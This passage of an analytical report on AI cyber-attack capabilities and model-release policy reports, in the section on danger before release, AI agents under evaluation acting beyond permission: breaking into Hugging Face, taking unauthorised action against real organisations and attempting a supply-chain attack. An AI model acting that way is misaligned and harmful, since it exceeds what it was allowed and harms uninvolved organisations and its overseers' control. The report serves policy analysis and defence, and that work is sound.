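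Zero Energy also had no security team, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onward. A mistake in the network's router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. A real attacker would have had to break into those outward-facing machines first or find another way in, such as a stolen password.

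In other respects the test was probably harder than many real attacks. The network was small and new, with no employees to trick and none of the half-forgotten systems that a hospital accumulates over decades. No human expert guided the models, and AISI thinks that expert guidance, better supporting software or a bigger budget could each improve the results.

The test is strong evidence that the best models can break into a carefully built network on their own when nobody is watching it. We can't infer how often they would break into a bank's network if it had a round-the-clock security team. A hospital with no security staff on duty at night is more like Zero Energy, and may well be easier to attack.

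Results from tests on real software and hardware are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

The most alarming claim about a real target is also the least certain. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that he was relaying what he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of models before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the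 NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, citing the Associated Press, reports that US officials later clarified that Mythos had found flaws during a controlled exercise and had not exploited them. Finding flaws in nearly all of those systems within hours would still be remarkable. But the exercise shows what authorised testers can learn about their own systems, and an outsider would usually have to get into a classified network before looking for flaws there.

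### Who has already misused AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described hackers who had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on other organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the hackers targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and the model did 80–90% of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the hackers broke into only a few of their targets.

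This is good evidence that a state-linked group will use a commercial model if it can. It also shows that hosted access has some value, because Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing and stop them.

Six months later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a plan by several well-known criminal groups to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password skip the second login check. Google inferred that an AI model had helped to find and exploit it, partly because the attackers' program contained tutorial-style notes and an invented severity score. Google told the tool's maintainers, which may have stopped the attack before it began. The case was the first in which Google found attackers using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

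Google also found groups linked to China and North Korea using AI to look for flaws. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Other attackers used services that sell anonymous accounts for the best commercial models, which weakens vetting.

On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) added: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The news site CyberScoop took this to mean that the public would have such hacking abilities within the year, despite developers' restrictions, but the agencies gave no date for that. They also wrote that AI already "lowers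 barriers for malicious actors", which is a concern about less skilled attackers as much as about states.

The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used free programs that security professionals had written to test their own networks, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of the programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

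### Sophisticated and opportunistic attackers

A sophisticated attacker can get a substitute for a restricted model. A large state can train its own, steal a copy, or pay skilled people to do the work by hand. An opportunistic attacker uses whatever is easy to get. This difference matters because only the harm a release adds counts against it, and the release may not help the most dangerous attacker the most.

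Suppose a state's hackers succeed in 16 attacks a year without a newly released model and 18 with it, and each success does 500 units of harm. Suppose also that amateurs make 1,000 attempts a year, of which 10 succeed without the model and 100 with it, and each success does 20 units of harm.

| Attacker | Successes without release | Successes with release | Harm per success | Harm added by release |
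|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers | 16 | 18 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Amateurs | 10 | 100 | 20 | 1,800 |

The state does far more damage in total, but the release adds more harm through the amateurs. If the state can get an equally good model elsewhere, it will succeed in 18 attacks either way, so the release adds nothing to the harm it does. A restriction delays only the attackers who lack a substitute, so any formal model of withholding has to account for which attackers have one.

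The result reverses if the release also gives the state a 2% chance of causing a 100,000-unit disaster that it couldn't cause otherwise. That adds 2,000 units of expected harm, which makes the state the bigger concern again. So the argument from state threats depends on whether the model would let a state do something new, and not just do its usual spying a little faster.

States appear to have substitutes, but imperfect ones. The hackers in the 2025 campaign chose Claude, an American commercial model, even though China has capable models of its own, so they presumably found it better or more convenient. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks. States also have a limited number of skilled hackers. If a model does 80–90% of the work, even a team that could carry out each attack by hand can attack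 several times as many targets.

The gain is easier to see for amateurs because they start with so little. It also does not depend on the most advanced models. AISI estimated in July that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, but cautioned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the latest jumps in ability. Amateurs are also harder to deter than governments, since a few may belong to Bostrom's group of people who do not mind being caught.

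Amateurs and states require different precautions. Refusals and monitoring on a hosted model will stop many amateurs, but a state can work around them with false identities or avoid them by stealing the weights. A developer has to guard the weights well to keep a model from a state, whether or not it sells access to the public. A hosted release with strong safeguards may therefore add little to the threat from states. Publishing the weights would give both kinds of attacker the model's full capabilities, although this would help a state less if it already had a similar model.

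### Whether the damage comes before the repair

GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 15 hours to take over Zero Energy, while a patch can take six months to reach most of a company's machines. If nobody noticed the intrusion, an attacker with such a model could break in long before many victims had installed the fix. Attackers used the flaw in MONAI Label before a patch existed, and were trying to exploit the Java flaw two days after its fix came out. The defenders seem to have been quicker in Google's case, because they found the criminals' exploit before its mass use.

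The national figures are less clear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. This fits Mosk's finding that attackers had not exploited more of the Glasswing firms' flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November British officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of new flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

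These statements can both be true. Attackers may have switched to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total by as much. The total may also have begun to grow too recently for the earlier figures to show it. The NCSC expects the worse case, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months.

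Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least for now. An attacker can run an AI agent and try again if it fails. A hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network without supervision risks shutting down the wrong machine, and Chismon considers autonomous defences too immature to rely on. But he is describing a delay in using AI to run defences, which does not affect developers who check their own code before release.

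### How grave the loss would be

This premise has the least evidence. The recorded cases involve spying, attempted intrusions and break-ins at individual organisations, and none caused harm close to the long failure of hospitals and power supplies in the worked example. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. AISI's results on Cooling Tower are a reason to take the warning seriously, but a successful attack on one simulated plant is very different from disabling a country's power supply for weeks.

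A state that could cause such a disaster also needs a reason to do it. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In peacetime those goals usually include stealing secrets, which can badly damage a government without killing anyone. The danger would be greater in a war, when fear of retaliation might no longer restrain a state. Anyone who uses the state threat to justify a strict limit therefore has to estimate the chance of war, which AISI's tests cannot measure, as well as the model's abilities.

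The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that none will happen. GPT-6 Astra had been available for only three months when AISI published its results, and attackers who use cheap open models have weaker tools than the ones AISI tested. A supporter of a strict ceiling would add that people cannot wait for a disaster to learn how likely one is.

A release can also do grave harm without a single catastrophe. In the worked example, small attacks do 60 units of harm, while faster repair and ordinary uses bring 140 units of benefit. If newly enabled amateurs pushed the harm from small attacks above 140, the release would do more harm than good even with no risk of catastrophe. That harm would have to more than double, which is plausible if attacks become cheap enough to run by the thousand. A utilitarian would count this harm, but a security-first rule that caps only the probability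 of catastrophe would not limit it. A developer worried about amateurs would therefore need a second limit on the total harm from ordinary crime.

### How much ordinary security prevents

Sceptics reply that defenders already know how to stop most of these attacks, and the NCSC's findings give them considerable support. None of the weaknesses behind the attacks it saw this autumn was new, and it believes that good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. Security teams can also spot the attackers' programs easily because they produce a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, though the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. The Five Eyes agencies said "these actions are not new" of their own advice, which was to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install patches faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in.

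Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the objection that Mythos Preview was not so exceptional, because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests. If a rival's model was just as capable, withholding Mythos Preview protected people less than Anthropic's announcement suggested. But this can also worry supporters of restriction, because it means more than one company had to keep its model out of attackers' hands.

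The sceptics are right about most of the attacks on record, but their argument is weaker for future attacks, because those that good practice would have prevented came mainly from people using basic methods and cheap models. Zero Energy followed many recognised good practices, and two models still took it over. A security team, which it lacked, might have stopped them, since 15 hours is long enough for a person to notice something odd. AISI's results suggest that careful design alone may no longer be enough to protect a network that nobody monitors.

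Defenders may also know how to fix a weakness and still not do it, as happened in English hospitals before WannaCry. If a model lets amateurs search every hospital in a country for old weaknesses, the fact that each hospital could have fixed them does little to protect the public. A slower release would help the hospitals only if someone paid for the repairs during the delay.

### Danger before any release

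Limits on public release address only the danger from outsiders who get the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No rule about which customers may use a model would have prevented this, because the agents belonged to the developer. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

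AISI had a similar accident. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. Its *Incident Report* explains that some agents AISI was testing had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI had given them access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters to see what they could do. Its later investigation found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people install. In simulations AISI ran in September, GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

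These incidents involved no hostile state or criminal, yet they affected real organisations. They also show that testing, which both frameworks rely on to estimate the risk of a release, can itself do harm, because a developer has to give a model freedom to act in order to learn how dangerous it is. A security-first developer would therefore need to apply its limit before the first test, for example by keeping the model off the open internet until it had checked that the test network was sealed. It would also have to count the months of internal use before launch as part of the risk, even if it never released the model.

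## Whom withholding a model delays

A developer that withholds a model delays only the people who can't get the same ability another way. If an extortion gang can download a nearly equal model next month, withholding delays the gang by a month. A hospital technician whose employer forbids downloaded models may wait for years. Both frameworks count only the harm that a release adds, so applying either one requires knowing who already has a substitute.

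### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate about publishing AI models. Earlier studies had often shown that an open model could do something harmful without showing that people couldn't already do it. For example, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so can a web search.

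Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences people already have. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found that six were incomplete.

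The added risk from open models differed from one misuse to another. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, it was already considerable in 2024, because people could adapt an open image generator to depict a particular person and had done so many times. For automated searches for software flaws, it was low, because free tools had existed for years and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attackers who had used open models for this purpose. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Britain's NCSC has since seen attackers use cheap open models in real break-ins, so the 2024 finding about software flaws can no longer be relied on, though the method of assessing added risk still works.

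Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their six steps are not a complete rule for deciding on release. The steps don't include a comparison of benefits and risks, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says the added risk should be expressed as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

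### A model of who has to wait

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey models the question of substitutes mathematically. In his scenario, a laboratory already has a dual-use AI model that three groups could use. Sophisticated attackers look for substitutes if the laboratory withholds it. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't, but their number grows as access gets easier. The third group, defenders, consists of many separate organisations and software maintainers.

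The laboratory has four policies to choose from. It can keep the model under controlled access, or give it to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with almost none. Commey scores each policy by its welfare:

welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) × (b − H) dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits and H the flow of harm. The integral adds them up over all future time, and the discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. The last term, I, is a one-off loss from irreversible damage, such as the permanent spread of published weights. Controlled access can also cause such a loss, for instance if someone breaks into the provider.

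H has two parts. The first is misuse by opportunistic attackers. The second depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do, and it grows faster than that gap, so a large lead for the attackers does disproportionate damage.

Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each wait a random time for a substitute good enough for the task. Commey describes the wait with a yearly rate, and the average wait in years is 1 divided by that rate. His baseline rate for attackers is 0.95, so they wait about 1.05 years on average. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft and a rival's release, the rates for those routes are added together.

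Someone who gets the ability at time T and keeps it for good has access worth e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ today. Averaging over all possible waiting times for a group with rate λ gives

discounted access = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

With a discount rate of 0.35, the attackers' discounted access is 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and the defenders' is 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. If the laboratory published the weights and both groups could use them immediately, each would have 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86. Restriction therefore reduces the defenders' access by 33% and the attackers' by only 27%, although the laboratory wanted the attackers to lose more.

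Attackers do better than defenders on this measure whenever they find substitutes at a higher rate, whatever the discount rate. But these are averages, and at the baseline rates defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time. The measure also ignores opportunistic attackers and how much damage each group can do, so more access for attackers doesn't by itself make restriction the worse policy.

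### When release helps the attackers more

Commey also calculates how much a release adds to each group by a given date, multiplying the model's usefulness to the group, q, by the chance that the group would still have no substitute, e^(−λt). The first row below applies this formula to his baseline rates, with the model equally useful to both sides. The other two rows are his examples where release adds more to the attackers. All three are calculated for one year ahead.

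| Case | Attackers' rate | Defenders' rate | Usefulness to attackers | Usefulness to defenders | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model far more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the second row, most defenders would have found a substitute within the year, so release adds about 3.7 times as much ability for attackers as for defenders. In the third row, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, which would normally favour release. But the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, which slightly outweighs the difference in speed.

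The table does not include amateurs. They hardly look for substitutes, so the rate at which they find them is close to zero, and a release gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness.

### The threshold for release

In a simplified version of the model, harm rises in direct proportion to the attackers' ability. The case for publishing is then always stronger when substitutes arrive faster, because more of the harm would happen anyway. Commey shows that there can be a rate of arrival above which publishing is better than controlled access.

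Suppose that sophisticated attackers who have the ability do 1 unit of harm a year, or 2.86 units in total after discounting. Suppose also that publishing would be 2 units worse than controlled access if those attackers could never find a substitute. At a rate of λ, a share λ ÷ (λ + 0.35) of the 2.86 units happens even under controlled access. The two policies are equal when

2.86 × λ ÷ (λ + 0.35) = 2

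This gives a rate of about 0.82, or an average wait of about 15 months. If the attackers would find a substitute sooner than that, publishing is better.

The threshold doesn't always exist. If publishing started out 3 units worse, even an instant substitute would remove only 2.86 of them, so controlled access would be better however quickly sophisticated attackers could get a substitute. That can happen when opportunistic attackers would do a lot of damage or when the irreversible loss is large. If the ordinary benefits are big enough, publishing is better even when sophisticated attackers have no substitute. So a developer can't justify publishing a model just by showing that a hostile state already has one like it.

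### What the model's rankings depend on

The defender-first policy scores highest with the baseline inputs, but it gives defenders a head start only if they finish their repairs before attackers find substitutes. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, then repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for each input.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Best policy in this share of settings | Share with wider ranges |
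|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, then public | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The third column shows the share of settings in which each policy wins. Commey chose the inputs and their ranges as illustrations, so the 43.6% for safeguarded open weights is not the probability that they are the best policy. Controlled access won 7.7% of the settings with narrower ranges, but was nearly tied for first with the wider ones.

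The patterns within the results are more useful than the totals. Controlled access was the best option in 2.5% of the settings in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. Opportunistic misuse and the size of the ordinary benefits both mattered more than how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Controlled access was best in 25.3% of settings in the quarter where they find them slowest and 12.9% in the quarter where they find them fastest. Debates that focus on how soon China will have the same model may therefore be about one of the less important inputs.

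Two assumptions limit how useful Commey's model is to a developer. He treats hosted and gated access as a single policy under which ordinary defenders start without the ability. But a company that can buy access to a hosted AI model doesn't need a substitute, so the result fits a tightly restricted AI model better than one on general sale. He also assumes that attackers' and defenders' waits are independent. When a rival publishes weights, however, both groups can download them on the same day, and the outcome then depends on who puts them to use first.

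Nobody has measured whether attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. In one well-documented case, a defender found one quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. But Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and a defender less familiar with them, such as a hospital, would probably have taken longer.

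### How far open weights trail

For many attackers, the obvious substitute for a withheld model is one they can download. In July, AISI reported that downloadable models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from short cyber tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from longer simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

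Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but at that price an amateur can afford hundreds of failed attempts.

Other measurements of the lag are somewhat higher. An October entry in *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber ability. Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months for general ability since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, which would make open models look closer than they are.

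For at least four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, attackers could not download an equally capable model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open model on cyber when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 followed in August. If it trailed the closed models by six or seven months, it matched those of January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. These measurements don't support the argument the newsletter Risky Business made in June, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that there was no longer any point in debating whether to withhold Mythos Preview.

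However, an attacker only needs a model that can do a particular task, and a weaker one may be enough. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before it ships them to users. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into working exploits before the update reached users. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release, and the victim had to click only once. Withholding a stronger model does little to delay an attacker who plans to do this.

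Running a downloaded model also takes hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, eleven days after it began offering hosted access, and recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. A state has that many, but a small gang or hospital would have to rent them or wait for a smaller version of the model. The risk can also grow after release as users retrain the weights, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats a comparison made on the day of release as insufficient.

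### Copying and theft

Rivals can also build a substitute by distillation, training one model on another model's answers. In a joint US advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale. According to the agencies, the six companies sent American models millions of requests, often through resellers that hid who was asking. They say this greatly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. Moonshot allegedly used large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

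Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had copied by mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The general accusation doesn't depend on that date, but the error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details.

If the agencies are broadly right, hosted access helps rivals produce the substitutes that later make withholding look pointless. A developer that sells a model to the public gives its rivals millions of answers to learn from, far more than if it limited the model to vetted partners. The published lags mostly measure how far open models trail closed ones that were on general sale. A rival might need longer to match a model it has never been able to query. Commey's model leaves out this effect, because its attackers' rate doesn't depend on how many people the laboratory gives access to.

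There is much less evidence about theft. Commey names it as one route to a substitute but gives no figure for it. The nearest public examples are leaks. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, released in March 2023, to show how hard it is to enforce limits on access to a model's weights. A thief gets the whole model at once, no matter how far ahead of rival models it was.

### "Others will release it anyway"

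Saxe thinks any attempt to stop these abilities from spreading "just clearly won't work", because it would require the United States and China to cooperate more than they have on other issues. He wants American companies to publish stronger open weights. Otherwise, he argues, much of the democratic world will run Chinese models that execute commands on its servers, which he considers more dangerous than anything attackers would gain. He doesn't estimate either risk. State-linked hackers also used Claude Code in 2025, which is evidence against his expectation that attackers will avoid monitored models.

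Companies have put a version of the argument into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the policies of at least six developers took rivals' models into account. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's had a similar clause, but OpenAI could lower its safeguards only if overall risk didn't rise meaningfully, and it had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

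Williams and colleagues explain why the risk might rise anyway. Misuse would stay at the same level only if attackers already knew about the rival's unprotected model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two models together. They doubt that the first two conditions hold and think the third unlikely. A company may also misjudge its rival, because it can't see all of the rival's safeguards and has a commercial reason to think poorly of them. They add that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

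A security-first official can accept that substitutes exist and conclude that governments and companies should control more of the routes to them. In Commey's terms, people's choices partly determine the attackers' rate. Suppose that distillation and resold accounts contribute 0.40 of the baseline rate of 0.95. If developers closed those routes, the rate would fall to 0.55, the average wait would rise from about 1.05 years to 1.8, and the attackers' discounted access would drop to 1.75, below the defenders' 1.90. But many defenders use the open models that distillation helps to create. If losing those models cut the defenders' own rate from 0.70 to 0.40, their discounted access would fall to 1.52, below the attackers' 1.75. Controlling the routes works best where it slows attackers without slowing defenders, as with guarding weights against theft.

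The official also objects that the prediction helps to make itself true. Suppose three companies have equally capable flaw-finding models, and a catastrophe becomes 2 percentage points more likely if any of them publishes its weights. If each company expects the others to publish, each calculates that its own release adds no risk, and all three publish. If each expected the others to hold back, it would attribute the full 2-point increase to its own release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives this as a reason for caution about including competitors' future models in the baseline, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

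Risk can also build up slowly. Suppose each new model adds 0.08 percentage points of risk compared with the best model already available. Each release stays under a ceiling of 0.1 points, but ten of them add 0.8. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can always pass such a test by taking smaller steps, and that small steps by ten companies at once add up to a large one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and advises against comparing a new model with every other model on the market, because some of those already lack adequate safeguards.

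One remedy is to compare each model with a world that has no modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. In the example, the second release would reach 0.16 points and fail. But that baseline would forbid a company from publishing a near copy of a model anyone can already download, even though the ban would protect hardly anybody. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state it and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same worry that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk.

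A utilitarian can meet these objections and still use marginal risk, but the calculation has to include how a release affects what other developers do next. Suppose publishing a model adds only 0.02 points directly, because a good substitute exists, but makes a rival 10 percentage points more likely to publish a stronger model that would add 1 point. The indirect effect is 0.1 points, five times the direct one. It is also much harder to estimate, and a company that wants to publish has an incentive to leave it out.

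Whether the substitute already exists also matters. If a developer claims that attackers can download an equally capable model today, outsiders can test that model on the same tasks. If the developer claims that somebody will publish one next year, it is forecasting decisions that it may influence.

Suppliers of open weights do sometimes hold back. In August Z.ai said it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Two weeks gives a hospital little time to patch anything, but the delay shows that a Chinese supplier will at least consider the danger before publishing. Governments have done less about open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported the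 same month that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk covered certain closed models and, so far, no open ones.

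## Giving defenders access before the public

If a developer expects attackers to find a substitute for its flaw-finding model within a year, it can use that year to get the model to defenders. Under a defender-first window, companies that write hospital software might get the model in April and everyone else in October. A utilitarian and a security-first official can both support this policy, for different reasons.

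A utilitarian asks whether the repairs defenders make during their head start prevent more harm than the delay causes. In the worked example, immediate full release was worth 30 units when it added 0.5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If a six-month head start lets defenders repair enough software to cut the harm from small attacks from 60 units to 40, and the added risk to 0.2 points, the later release is worth 100 + 40 − 40 − 20 = 80 units. If the delay causes 20 units of harm, the policy is worth 60, which is more than either immediate full release or hosted access, which was worth 47.5.

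The security-first official favors the window because few people hold the ability while it lasts. But an added risk of 0.2 points is still above a ceiling of 0.1, so this official would keep the window open after six months, until further repairs or the spread of substitutes brought the risk below the ceiling. The utilitarian, who may also support opening the window, would close it as soon as another month of waiting would do more harm than good.

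### From disclosing flaws to releasing models

People who find a flaw in software usually give the software's maintainers 90 days to fix it before publishing, which is a small version of this policy. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of this practice to a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu. In that model, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the software's maker decides when to issue a patch. Immediate publication exposes users before a patch exists, but if the coordinator never publishes, the maker has little reason to hurry. The best deadline gives the maker enough time to write a patch while still pressing it to start.

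Some researchers doubted that the practice did much good. Eric Rescorla reported in 2005 that he saw no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws made software substantially better.

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for disclosure to protect people. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before somebody else finds it, and attackers must need longer to turn the patch into an exploit than users need to install it. AI makes all three less likely to hold, since many people can now easily find the same flaw and attackers can work backwards from a patch in hours instead of days or weeks. Keeping one flaw secret therefore protects users less than it used to. A developer can still give defenders a head start by controlling who can use the model that finds the flaws.

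OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 also relied on delay. The largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, but nobody could use that time to make the public immune to convincing fake text. A delay is more useful for a model that finds software flaws, since defenders can fix specific programs before the public gets access.

### Why equal access need not help the defender

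Landolt and colleagues built a game to test whether either side gains an advantage when a developer gives the same model to defenders and attackers, such as a hospital's software supplier and an extortion gang, on the same day. In the game, a laboratory moves first and decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. It can release the model to everyone at once, give defenders a head start of 1 to 48 weeks, or withhold it from both sides for all 48 weeks.

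A defender and an attacker then race over one or more flaws. Each week, each side tries one step on one flaw, with a chance of success that depends on its model. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and publish a patch. Users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker must either find the flaw and build an exploit or work backwards from the published patch. A working exploit does one unit of damage a week at first, and less as users install the patch.

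A step with a weekly success rate of q takes 1/q weeks on average. With Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker's estimated rates are 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for building an exploit, so the exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The defender's rates for its three steps are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.37, and publishing takes one more week, for a total of about 10.2 weeks. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, the older model, gives the other figures below. These figures leave out the attacker's route through the published patch.

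| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch published | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model doubles the attacker's lead, partly because Mythos Preview's largest estimated gain is in building exploits. If a new model instead doubled both sides' Opus 4.6 success rates at every step, the attacker's lead would shrink, but only from 1.5 weeks to 1.2. AI speeds up all of the attacker's work, but it doesn't shorten the nine weeks users need to install the patch.

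Landolt and colleagues solved the full game by working backwards from the last week. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses barely changed, falling from 13.79 units to 13.22. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was one model behind, losses fell to 9.47 and attack frequency to 0.26. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides gave the defender no such lead, because the defender also had to use the older model.

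The speed of writing and testing patches affected the results most. This agrees with the evidence from Project Glasswing that flaws take longer to fix than to find, and it suggests that a head start benefits defenders more if they get help with testing.

### How far to trust the 80–95% result

The success rates are estimates, so Landolt and colleagues varied them. For each of four upgrades from one model to the next, they drew 150 random sets of rates and solved a version of the game with a single flaw for each set. A head start for defenders was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws.

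| Upgrade | Draws in which a head start was best | Median head start | Attacks averted, compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|
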